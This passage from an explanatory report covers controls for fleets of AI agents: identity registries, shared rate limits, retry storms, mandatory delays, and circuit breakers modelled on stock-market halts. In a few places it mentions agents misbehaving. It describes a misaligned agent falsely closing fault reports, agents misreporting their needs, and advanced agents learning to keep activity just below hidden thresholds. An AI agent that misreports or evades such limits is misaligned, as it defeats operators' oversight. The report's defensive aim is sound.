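Vendors are releasing products before that advice arrives. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. The launch is little indication of how many companies use such controls. Most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's, so many probably lack even the separate log entries in step six.

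The February paper focuses on agents inside a company and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This omission matters to infrastructure operators, who must deal with agents belonging to customers, suppliers and strangers. An operator can require outsiders' agents to register before using its official interfaces, but an agent that gets in through a security flaw bypasses that requirement.

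### Why identify an agent that may be misaligned

The main objection to this work is that a correctly identified agent can still pursue the wrong goal. A maintenance agent that closes fault reports without arranging repairs would sign each false closure with a valid key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) raises a related problem. A key does not guarantee who is operating an agent or that its code is unaltered. The paper proposes a mathematical proof that the agent is running the expected program, and tests the idea in a prototype. ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents prove they are running unmodified code. Such a proof would expose a substituted program, but the original program could still be misaligned, or a hidden instruction could mislead it.

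The objection is correct, but identity makes other protections possible. South and colleagues argue that formal permissions restrict what an agent can do even if it is misaligned or someone has tricked it. A system can enforce different permissions for different agents only if it can tell them apart. To enforce a limit that many agents share, it also has to know whose actions to count together.

Identifying agents also lets staff shut down some without stopping the rest. Suppose the supplier of 800 of the company's 2,000 purchasing agents releases a faulty update. If the registry records each agent's supplier and software version, staff can revoke access for those 800 and keep the other 1,200 buying chemicals. Without that information, they would have to stop all 2,000 or guess which ones were affected. The registry should also record each agent's underlying model, in case the model is at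 fault.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving outsiders' agents a separate channel that an operator can close in an emergency while people continue to use the normal one. For example, a port could stop accepting bookings from agents but still let hauliers' staff book through its website. Agents might ignore their channel and use the website too, so Chan and colleagues propose attracting them to the channel with simpler interfaces and higher usage limits. This incentive weakens as agents get better at using websites designed for people.

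Identifying an agent also helps establish who is liable for the damage it causes. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. That case was fairly easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. If an unknown agent disrupts a port's booking system, the port may not know whom to sue. Linking agents to legal owners would help, and the prospect of paying for damage gives owners a reason to supervise their agents. Liability would not deter an owner who is out of reach of the courts, or compensate anyone if the owner has no money.

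### Stolen keys and false identities

An attacker who steals an agent's key can act as that agent, and the log will record the actions as normal. ASD's ACSC warns that theft is easier when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. Sharing also makes recovery harder, because if 50 agents use one key, staff can't revoke the attacker's access without cutting off all 50, and they can't tell from the log which actions were the attacker's.

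Short-lived tokens help if a thief steals only a token, but a thief who has the private key can keep requesting new tokens until staff remove that key from the registry. Companies can make private keys harder to steal by keeping them in hardware that signs messages without revealing the key. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines are for US government agencies and their cloud providers, and cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

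An attacker who can easily create new identities may not need to steal one. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many to gain more influence or avoid limits. If a port allowed each agent ten bookings a minute, someone with 1,000 registered agents could make 10,000. Chan and colleagues cite a similar fraud in which one person collected millions of dollars by using fake accounts to play computer-generated songs on Spotify.

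The port could instead apply the limit to each verified owner, however many agents the owner has. A determined attacker might then set up shell companies, so the port could also ask new owners for a deposit and start them with a low limit. These measures make false identities more expensive but don't eliminate them. The port therefore also needs a combined limit on all agents.

### Privacy and the failure of the registry

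A system that can trace every agent to a person can also reveal much about that person. South and colleagues warn that a company that provides logins for many services could track an agent across all of them, becoming "a potential single point of surveillance". Chan and colleagues add that leaked records could help attackers choose valuable targets, and that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

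Agents can be identified in ways that reveal less about their owners. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. An agent could also use a different pseudonym for each service. A port could still count each pseudonym's bookings, but several ports couldn't easily discover that one owner was flooding them all. For agents that can affect essential services, it seems reasonable to require a verified owner and restrict who can see the name. There is little need to verify the owner of an agent that only reads public timetables.

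The registry can become a single point of failure for every agent. An outage could stop them all within minutes, as the table of token lifetimes shows. An attacker who controlled the registry could do worse by admitting false agents or revoking real ones. Operators can run copies in separate places to survive an equipment failure, but copies that automatically accept the same changes will also accept an attacker's. Requiring two people to approve any bulk change would help, if staff can still revoke a dangerous fleet quickly. One option is to let one person suspend agents but require two to add or restore them.

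Operators also have to decide what happens when a service can't reach the registry. If the service accepts agents anyway, an attacker can get around revocation by blocking the connection. Refusing agents is safer as long as people can do the essential work themselves, so the water company's staff need to be able to log in and run the pumps without relying on the agent registry.

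## Limiting how much and how fast agents can act

A rate limit caps the number or value of actions allowed in a given period, like the $2 million an hour in the earlier exposure estimate. It works from the start, whereas staff can revoke an agent's access only after they notice a problem. How much protection it gives depends largely on whose actions it counts together.

### The token bucket

The token bucket is a common design for a rate limit. A payment system, for example, can keep a count of tokens for an agent, adding *r* tokens a minute up to a maximum of *b* and deducting one for each payment. When the count is zero, the agent has to wait. The agent starts any period of *t* minutes with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more, so it can make at most *b* + *rt* payments in that time. The maximum *b* limits how many payments the agent can make in a burst, while *r* limits its average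 rate over long periods.

Suppose a water company gives each of its 2,000 purchasing agents a bucket with *b* = 10 and *r* = 1, so each agent can make at most 70 payments in an hour. The table compares this with a single bucket that all the agents share, with *b* = 100 and *r* = 20.

| Most the fleet can do | A bucket for each agent | One shared bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the first minute | 22,000 | 120 |
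| Payments in an hour | 140,000 | 1,300 |
| Payments in 150 minutes | 320,000 | 3,100 |
| Value in 150 minutes, at $500 each | $160 million | $1.55 million |

In the earlier example, each agent paid one false invoice a minute, so the separate buckets would have stopped none of the payments, while the shared bucket would have stopped about 99% of them. The shared bucket also leaves room for normal business. If each agent usually makes three payments a day, the fleet makes 6,000, or 750 an hour over an eight-hour day.

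Separate limits are still useful, because one faulty agent could otherwise take every token in the shared bucket and leave the other 1,999 unable to buy anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a similar example in which a team of agents shares a daily allowance of requests to an outside service. Each agent uses it freely, and the allowance runs out well before the end of the day, even for the agents that used little. Requiring a token from both the agent's bucket and the fleet's would prevent one agent from emptying the fleet's bucket alone.

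Limits on agents belong in the system that receives their requests, where agents can't change them. Asking agents to restrain themselves is less reliable. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

A shared bucket also needs a shared count. If five payment servers each keep their own copy of the fleet's bucket, the real limit is five times the intended one. If all five rely on one central counter, they are all affected when it fails. The company could instead give each server a fifth of the allowance, but some of it would go unused whenever one server was busier than the others.

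### What to count, and whose actions to count together

A limit on the number of actions may miss a single disastrous one, so operators may also need to limit value or physical effect.

| What the limit measures | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 20 payments a minute | One false payment of $5 million |
| Value | $2 million an hour | Thousands of one-cent payments that clog the system |
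| Physical effect | No more than 5% of pumping capacity switched off at once | Harm of another kind, such as contaminated water |

A token bucket can enforce any of these limits. If the limit is on value, a $500 payment would use 500 tokens. An action that could do several kinds of harm should need tokens from several buckets.

Operators also have to decide which agents' actions count toward the same limit. Besides the limits for each owner described earlier, they could set one for each model, since agents that share a model might fail together even if they belong to different companies. Only an organisation that sees all of those companies' requests, such as a bank or a port, can enforce this limit, and it needs to know which model each agent uses. Reid and colleagues note that organisations usually can't tell unless a shared agreement requires disclosure. Without that disclosure, the port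 would have to rely on its combined limit for all agents.

### Handling requests above the limit

The simplest way to handle actions over the limit is to refuse them. The agent gets the refusal immediately and can pass the job to a person, but it may retry at once.

A queue handles short peaks without refusing requests, but long queues add delay. In an example from *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, each request takes a tenth of a second to process. If the queue is ten times as long as the number of requests the server can handle at once, a new request takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. Google recommends short queues for steady traffic so that an overloaded server refuses requests early. Queues are also risky when an agent is faulty, because if staff revoke its access but forget its queued payments, the system will keep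 sending them as tokens become available.

Operators could also charge for excess activity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests small charges on interactions between agents, modelled on taxes meant to curb rapid financial trading, though it acknowledges drawbacks. A charge may persuade an owner to stop an agent from checking prices every second, but it does little to deter an attacker who has hijacked the agent, because the owner pays. Charges are therefore better for managing congestion than for preventing serious harm.

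Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lists giving errors to a consistent subset of clients as one option for a service that has to refuse some users. Suppose a port has to refuse a fifth of all requests, and each booking takes ten requests. If the port refuses requests at random, only about one booking in nine will finish without an error. If it always refuses the same fifth of hauliers, the other four fifths can book normally. To be fair, the port would need to rotate which hauliers it refuses.

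Operators should reserve some capacity that agents cannot use. A port that can handle 100 bookings a minute might let agents use 70 and keep 30 for people and emergencies. Google similarly suggests dropping background work before requests from people actively using a service. Reid and colleagues warn that agents competing for a resource may misreport how much they need it, so the port should judge a request's urgency by the registered role of the agent or person making it.

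### Retry storms

A refused request may be sent again, because most software retries after an error. Retrying is sensible after a brief fault but makes an overload worse. In an example from Google, a web page, a server and a second server behind it each make up to four attempts, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the overloaded database they rely on. A retry storm is an overload that repeated attempts create or prolong.

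An AI agent can add another layer of retries. If it also tries four times, the 64 attempts become 256. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes how an agent can use up its own quota this way, without any attacker, and finish none of its work. The blog recommends at most two or three retries per operation across all layers combined. So only one layer should retry, and the others should report the failure. An agent may complicate this by rewording its request or trying another tool, because the system might not recognise the new attempt as a retry.

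Software that does retry should wait longer after each failure and add a random element to the wait. Engineers call this exponential backoff with jitter. AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, gives this formula:

**delay = random number from 0 to 1 × min(20 seconds, base delay × 2ⁿ)**

Here *n* is the number of earlier retries, so it is 0 for the first. When a service refuses a request because of a rate limit, the base delay is one second. The first retry comes within one second, the second within two, the third within four, and so on up to the 20-second maximum. Without the random element, 2,000 agents refused at the same moment would all retry together. The random element spreads their first retries over one second and would spread a fifth round over 16 seconds, or about 125 a second. Random delays can also stop electrical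 equipment from switching on all at once.

AWS's latest retry software, which customers currently have to turn on, also has a token bucket for retries. The bucket holds 500 tokens and loses 14 for each retry after a server fault, so a client whose requests keep failing can retry 35 times before it has to stop. But each bucket usually covers only one client, so 2,000 agents with their own buckets could make 70,000 retries between them. Agents run by outsiders may not use backoff at all, so the service still needs its own limit.

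### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of persistent overload a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a surge in demand, starts the overload, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it going after the trigger has gone.

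*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation of a server that could answer 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Client software repeated any request that had gone four steps without an answer. The server recovered from a short surge, but after a longer one it never caught up, even though new demand had returned to 30, because it was spending much of its time on repeats of requests it had already answered. Exponential backoff prevented this failure. Answering new requests before retries also prevented it, without the extra waiting that backoff causes.

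Efficiency can make a system vulnerable. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which is a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. An operator that let AI agents use all the extra capacity would save money on most days but have no margin when the cache failed.

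Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by refusing requests. The sample includes only incidents serious enough for a public report, so it may underrepresent shorter failures.

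An overloaded service may not recover even when demand returns to its previous level. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still working, demand may have to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can restart. A fixed limit of 10,000 would help prevent the failure but couldn't end it, so operators need a way to lower limits quickly and raise them gradually afterwards. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and imitation services to predict when a system is vulnerable to this kind of failure.

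### The October 2025 AWS outage

AWS suffered a failure of this kind at its Northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025. It involved conventional automation, not AI agents, but it shows how automated systems can cause a collapse even when each follows its rules.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began with a conflict between two copies of a program that updates internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the current one, then applies it to a list of addresses. One copy was running unusually slowly when the other applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the main regional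 service. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers did it by hand. A second check immediately before the change might have prevented the outage.

AWS restored the address information by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages its physical servers then became overloaded. That system had lost its temporary claims, called leases, on many of the servers. It had so many leases to renew that attempts expired before it could finish them, and it queued more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they limited how much incoming work the system accepted and began restarting selected machines to clear the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed all the leases.

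The throttling also affected legitimate customers, many of whom saw the message "request limit exceeded" when they tried to start new virtual servers. AWS began relaxing the limits at 11:23 a.m., and this part of its service returned to normal at 1:50 p.m. The original database fault had lasted less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

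A safety mechanism caused some of the later disruption. AWS automatically tests its network equipment and stops sending traffic to anything that fails. During the recovery, new servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the tests. The automation removed working capacity until engineers turned off part of it at 9:36 a.m. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when these tests fail. It also planned to limit incoming work in one of its systems based on the length of the queue. The same approach would suit agents that protect infrastructure, because 500 agents that each disconnect a suspicious pump could cut off a city's water, even though disconnecting a single pump may be helpful.

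### Delays before irreversible actions

A limit on speed still lets some harmful actions through. For irreversible actions, an operator can add a mandatory delay between the agent's decision and its effect, so that people have time to cancel. Reid and colleagues propose such clearance periods for deals between agents from different organisations, where one side can't undo a deal by itself. In their example, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000 and corrects the limit during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would give the buyer time to cancel before the supplier ships anything.

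A delay only helps if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. If the water company takes 150 minutes to stop its agents from paying false invoices, a one-hour delay would let staff cancel the final hour's payments, saving $60 million of the $150 million. Saving the full amount would require a delay of at least 150 minutes. Combining the one-hour delay with the shared bucket would reduce the loss to $950,000, because at most 1,900 payments could take effect in the first 90 minutes.

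This protection burdens legitimate users on every transaction. If a supplier waits for final payment before shipping, a one-day delay means the goods arrive a day later. A water company with ten days of chlorine in stock can accept that, but a hospital that needs a ventilator part can't. Sellers may also have to hold stock for orders that buyers later cancel, and an agent could exploit free cancellation by reserving far more than its owner needs. It makes sense to reserve long delays for large or irreversible actions and to exempt payments to established suppliers up to a modest total.

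Reid and colleagues also suggest mandatory delays to calm markets in which many agents react to one another. For example, thousands of shopping agents might switch to the same energy supplier after a small price cut. This would force the supplier to raise its price, and the agents would all move to the next one. A delay would give people time to respond, but if every agent waited the same ten minutes, they would still all switch together. Delays of random length would spread out the switches.

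### How limits fail

The easiest mistake is to set a limit so high that it never restricts anything, as with the separate buckets for the 2,000 agents. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are hard to choose. Managers may start with a sensible limit and raise it whenever someone complains, until it no longer protects anything. They could test a limit by replaying past activity to check that normal work fits within it, then simulating the whole fleet acting at maximum speed.

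A limit that works over an hour can still be too loose over a day. At 20 payments a minute, agents could pay $14.4 million in false invoices in 24 hours without exceeding the shared bucket's refill rate. A second limit of 8,000 payments a day would reduce this to $4 million and still allow a third more payments than the usual 6,000. Slow theft could continue for weeks under both limits, so the company also needs to check where its money is going.

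Besides posing as many agents, an attacker can stay under a limit by splitting a large action into smaller ones. For example, a hijacked agent could split a $50,000 payment into 100 payments of $500 to avoid an approval rule for large sums. Adding up payments to the same recipient would expose the splitting, unless the attacker used many recipients. If a company pays through several banks, each bank sees only part of the total, so the company has to enforce the combined limit before payments leave its own systems.

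Finally, a limit can block urgent work. After a storm, a water company may need to order a month's worth of pipes and pumps in an afternoon. If faulty agents have already used up the shared purchasing limit, the agents doing useful work can't buy anything. If the company reserves part of that limit for people, staff can place the most important orders themselves. The company could also let two managers raise the limit for a few hours, after which it would reset automatically. Attackers might fake an emergency to get the limit raised, so the higher limit should cover only purchases the emergency requires, and managers should confirm the emergency with staff on site before raising the limit.

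## Automatic halts and the lessons of stock market crashes

Unlike a rate limit, which applies all the time, a circuit breaker automatically slows or halts activity only when a measurement crosses a threshold, so it can be much stricter without obstructing normal work. US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and their record is the best evidence available on how to stop fast automated systems that react to one another.

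### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account, which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published that September. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program designed to sell, regardless of price, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute.

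That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades counted towards the volume that set the program's pace. If a market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program following a 9% rule would aim to sell 900 in the next. If traders pass contracts around until volume reaches 80,000, it would aim to sell 7,200, even though no new investors want to buy. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

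By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1%. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The futures trade body FIA explained that the mechanism is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. During the pause, traders can submit new orders for the exchange to match against the waiting sales. The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone finding or stopping the original seller.

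CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had an interest in praising its own mechanism, said the pause gave traders time to supply the missing buy orders. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at the best price ahead of slower traders. This evidence all comes from one event, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause. The market also remained fragile for a while, as FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

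The pause covered only the futures contract. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny because dealers had posted token bids they never expected anyone to accept. Similarly, a breaker on a bank's payment system would not protect a port that the same faulty agents had already reached.

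### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once activated that code. When customers' orders arrived with the setting switched on, the eighth server ran the old code, which split them into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares, so the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 orders into 4 million trades.

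Knight missed several warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Engineers searched for the fault while the system continued to trade, and they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well.

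Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $148 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic stop tied to the account's $2 million limit would have taken effect in about a second, without anyone having to understand the fault. Knight also had no rule for when its engineers should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required brokers to have better controls. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must control these checks directly and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied.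 It confirmed that its existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the system that sent orders to exchanges malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks came before that system, and none compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it.

An infrastructure operator can avoid this mistake by placing its last check immediately before an agent's action takes effect. For example, a water company could compare the payments about to leave its bank account with the invoices its staff have approved. The check also needs a sensible threshold. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings from the body that supervises US brokers, criticises firms that set unreasonable limits, relied on several separate control systems without considering their combined total, or lacked procedures for returning temporarily raised limits to normal.

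### Market-wide halts and price bands

US exchanges had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the flash crash was not deep enough to trigger them. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. The exchanges lowered the thresholds and began measuring falls in the S&P 500 instead of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers only 30 companies. They also introduced price bands for individual stocks. The table combines the market-wide rules from the legal news site JD Supra, the single-stock rules from *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* and the futures rules from CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

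| What it covers | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, but only before 3:25 p.m. |
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 20% | Market closes for the day |
| One stock | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
| US share-index futures, overnight | Price moves 3.5% within an hour | Two-minute pause |
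| Energy futures | Price moves 10% within an hour | Two-minute pause |

A stock's band usually extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. The percentage depends on the stock and its price, and can be higher for very cheap shares. No trade can take place outside the band, so a sudden fall can no longer lead to sales at a penny. The 15-second wait prevents a pause when the price reaches the edge only briefly.

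### How the halts worked in practice

On 24 August 2015, the single-stock bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 stocks and funds. The S&P 500 fell only about 5% that morning, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. With many of those shares paused or not yet open for trading, the dealers couldn't judge that value, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Each pause followed its rule correctly, but together they made the market harder to price. The exchanges later revised how stocks reopen after a pause.

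China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and suspended it within a week. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The securities regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, saying it had done more harm than good. The two thresholds were so close that the first halt gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

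In the US, the 7% threshold halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The law firm Sidley reported that prices rose slightly after each halt but that the S&P 500 still ended the day sharply lower. The halts were meant to let investors trade in an orderly way, not to stop prices falling, and a pandemic was a good reason for prices to fall.

Studies of trading around those halts are fairly favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. It also found that exchanges reopened at significantly different times. The exchanges' own trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, announced similar research in 2022 and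 judged the halts effective. According to Investment Executive, it found that share returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts, although trading became more expensive.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may cause the price fall that triggers it. If traders expect trading to stop when prices have fallen 7%, those who need to sell may rush to do so at 6%, and their selling pushes the fall to 7%. This is called the magnet effect. Savers have a similar motive to withdraw their money before a bank suspends withdrawals.

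The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that the effect could arise even if every trader behaved sensibly, because traders would bring their orders forward to avoid being unable to trade. China's experience fits this theory, as do the events of 27 October 1997, the only day before 2020 on which the US market-wide halt took effect. Trading resumed after half an hour, and prices fell to the next threshold within 25 minutes.

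Neither case proves that the breaker caused the rush, because more bad news can also push prices quickly towards a threshold. In January 2016, investors in China were also worried about a weakening currency and the planned end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. More systematic studies disagree about whether limits have a magnet effect. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange sped up as they approached their upper daily limit, but the evidence for this near the lower limit was weak. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction, after which normal trading resumed. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed down about 12% without a final rush to the 13% threshold, although reaching it in the last half hour would not have stopped trading.

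The effect therefore seems to depend on the design. People have less reason to rush to trade before a halt if the halt is short, they know how trading will resume, and the next threshold is far away. AI agents could rush faster than people. Suppose a port stops accepting bookings from agents when 90% of its slots are full. Hauliers' agents might learn to book early and reserve more slots than they need, filling the slots even on an ordinary day. The port could reduce this incentive by continuing to accept a few bookings from each haulier during a halt.

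### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers use circuit breakers to stop one failing service from dragging down others. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the design in the 2007 book *Release It!*. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that requests can flow and "open" means that they can't. The breaker sits between a program and a service it depends on, and has three states:

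- **Closed:** requests pass through normally while the breaker counts failures. If too many fail, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request immediately, so the program doesn't waste time waiting and the service has a chance to recover. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets through one or a few test requests. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again and the wait restarts.

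Hystrix, a circuit breaker that Netflix released in 2012, had typical settings. By default, it cut off a service if at least half of 20 or more requests failed within a ten-second period, and it sent a test request five seconds later. The 20-request minimum prevented it from cutting off a healthy service because one request out of two had failed.

This design counts only failed requests, so it needs changing before it can protect a service from harmful agents. When an agent pays a false invoice, the payment usually succeeds, and Knight's 4 million trades succeeded too. A breaker for agents therefore has to measure harm, for example through the value of payments without a matching delivery. The half-open test also has to change, because a successful payment doesn't show whether the payer owed the money. A payment system might let ten of a water company's 2,000 purchasing agents resume with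 small payments and have staff check each one. The breaker also has to add up the whole fleet's actions, as the shared bucket for rate limits does.

### Tiered breakers for agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The breaker first raises transaction costs or lowers rate limits, either for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. If the problem grows, the response escalates, up to a pause of all non-essential agent activity. A halt automatically triggers an analysis of the problem, and full operation resumes only after the overseers have classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

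A halted stock market usually reopens after a fixed time, whether or not anyone understands what happened. That is reasonable if the main problem is a temporary shortage of buyers, as in 2010. It would be dangerous with hijacked purchasing agents, which would resume paying false invoices after 15 minutes. But waiting for an explanation could keep useful agents idle for days. An operator could instead restart the agents in steps, starting with those whose work is most urgent and easiest to check.

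Tomašev and colleagues add that a halt has to apply to any tasks an agent has delegated to others. They also warn that advanced agents will probably learn to keep their activity just below a fixed threshold, so they recommend hidden thresholds that change over time. Stock markets instead publish their thresholds so that everyone can prepare. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, but it would make halts harder for legitimate users to plan for, and agents might discover the threshold by testing it. A port could compromise by keeping the exact trigger secret but publishing what happens during a halt, including which bookings it will still accept.

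The proposal is a framework without numerical thresholds, so an operator has to work them out from its own records. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposed measures still need development.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the water company's breaker checks its purchasing agents every minute, and each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. With 525,600 checks a year, the company can expect about 53 false halts annually. If there is also one real incident a year and the breaker always detects it, only about 2% of halts would respond to a real incident.

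The breaker could still be worth having. In the earlier example, false invoices cost the company $1 million a minute and staff took 150 minutes to stop the agents. A breaker that acted within one minute would save $149 million, so the company would save money overall unless each false halt cost more than about $2.8 million. A 15-minute pause in ordering chlorine costs very little. The greater danger is that staff who have seen dozens of false halts will restart the agents without investigating, even when a halt is justified.

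Requiring a second signal before a full halt can remove most false alarms, but only if the two signals rarely give false alarms at the same time. The table assumes that there is one real incident a year and that every signal detects it.

| Condition for a full halt | False halts a year | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| One signal with a 0.01% false alarm rate | 53 | 2% |
| Two independent signals, each with a 0.01% rate | 0.005, or one in 190 years | 99.5% |
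| A signal with a 0.01% rate, confirmed by an independent one with a 1% rate | 0.5 | 66% |
| Two signals, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 26 | 4% |

A fairly poor second signal helps a lot if it is independent, while a better one that shares the first signal's faults hardly helps. The company might combine the rate of payments with the number of invoices that have no matching delivery in the warehouse's records. Two AI monitors built on the same model would be a bad choice because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Even signals from separate records can both mislead after a storm, when the company makes many urgent purchases and deliveries run late.

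Requiring two signals to agree also means missing more real incidents. If each signal independently detects 90% of incidents, only 81% will trigger both. A two-stage response reduces this problem because one signal is enough to slow the agents, and a second signal or a person's decision is needed only to stop them.

For example, the company could cut payments to a tenth of their current rate after the first alarm, then halt them if the second signal confirms the alarm or nobody clears it within ten minutes. In a real incident, the company would lose $1 million in the first minute, as it would with an immediate halt, and at most another $1 million over the next ten minutes. But if staff answer promptly, the 53 false alarms would cause less than nine hours of slower purchasing a year and almost no full halts.

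Brokers already use a similar system. A "hard" block rejects an order automatically, while a "soft" block holds it until an employee reviews it. FINRA recommends that employees record why they released an order and that a supervisor check those reasons. This could help prevent staff from dismissing alarms out of habit.

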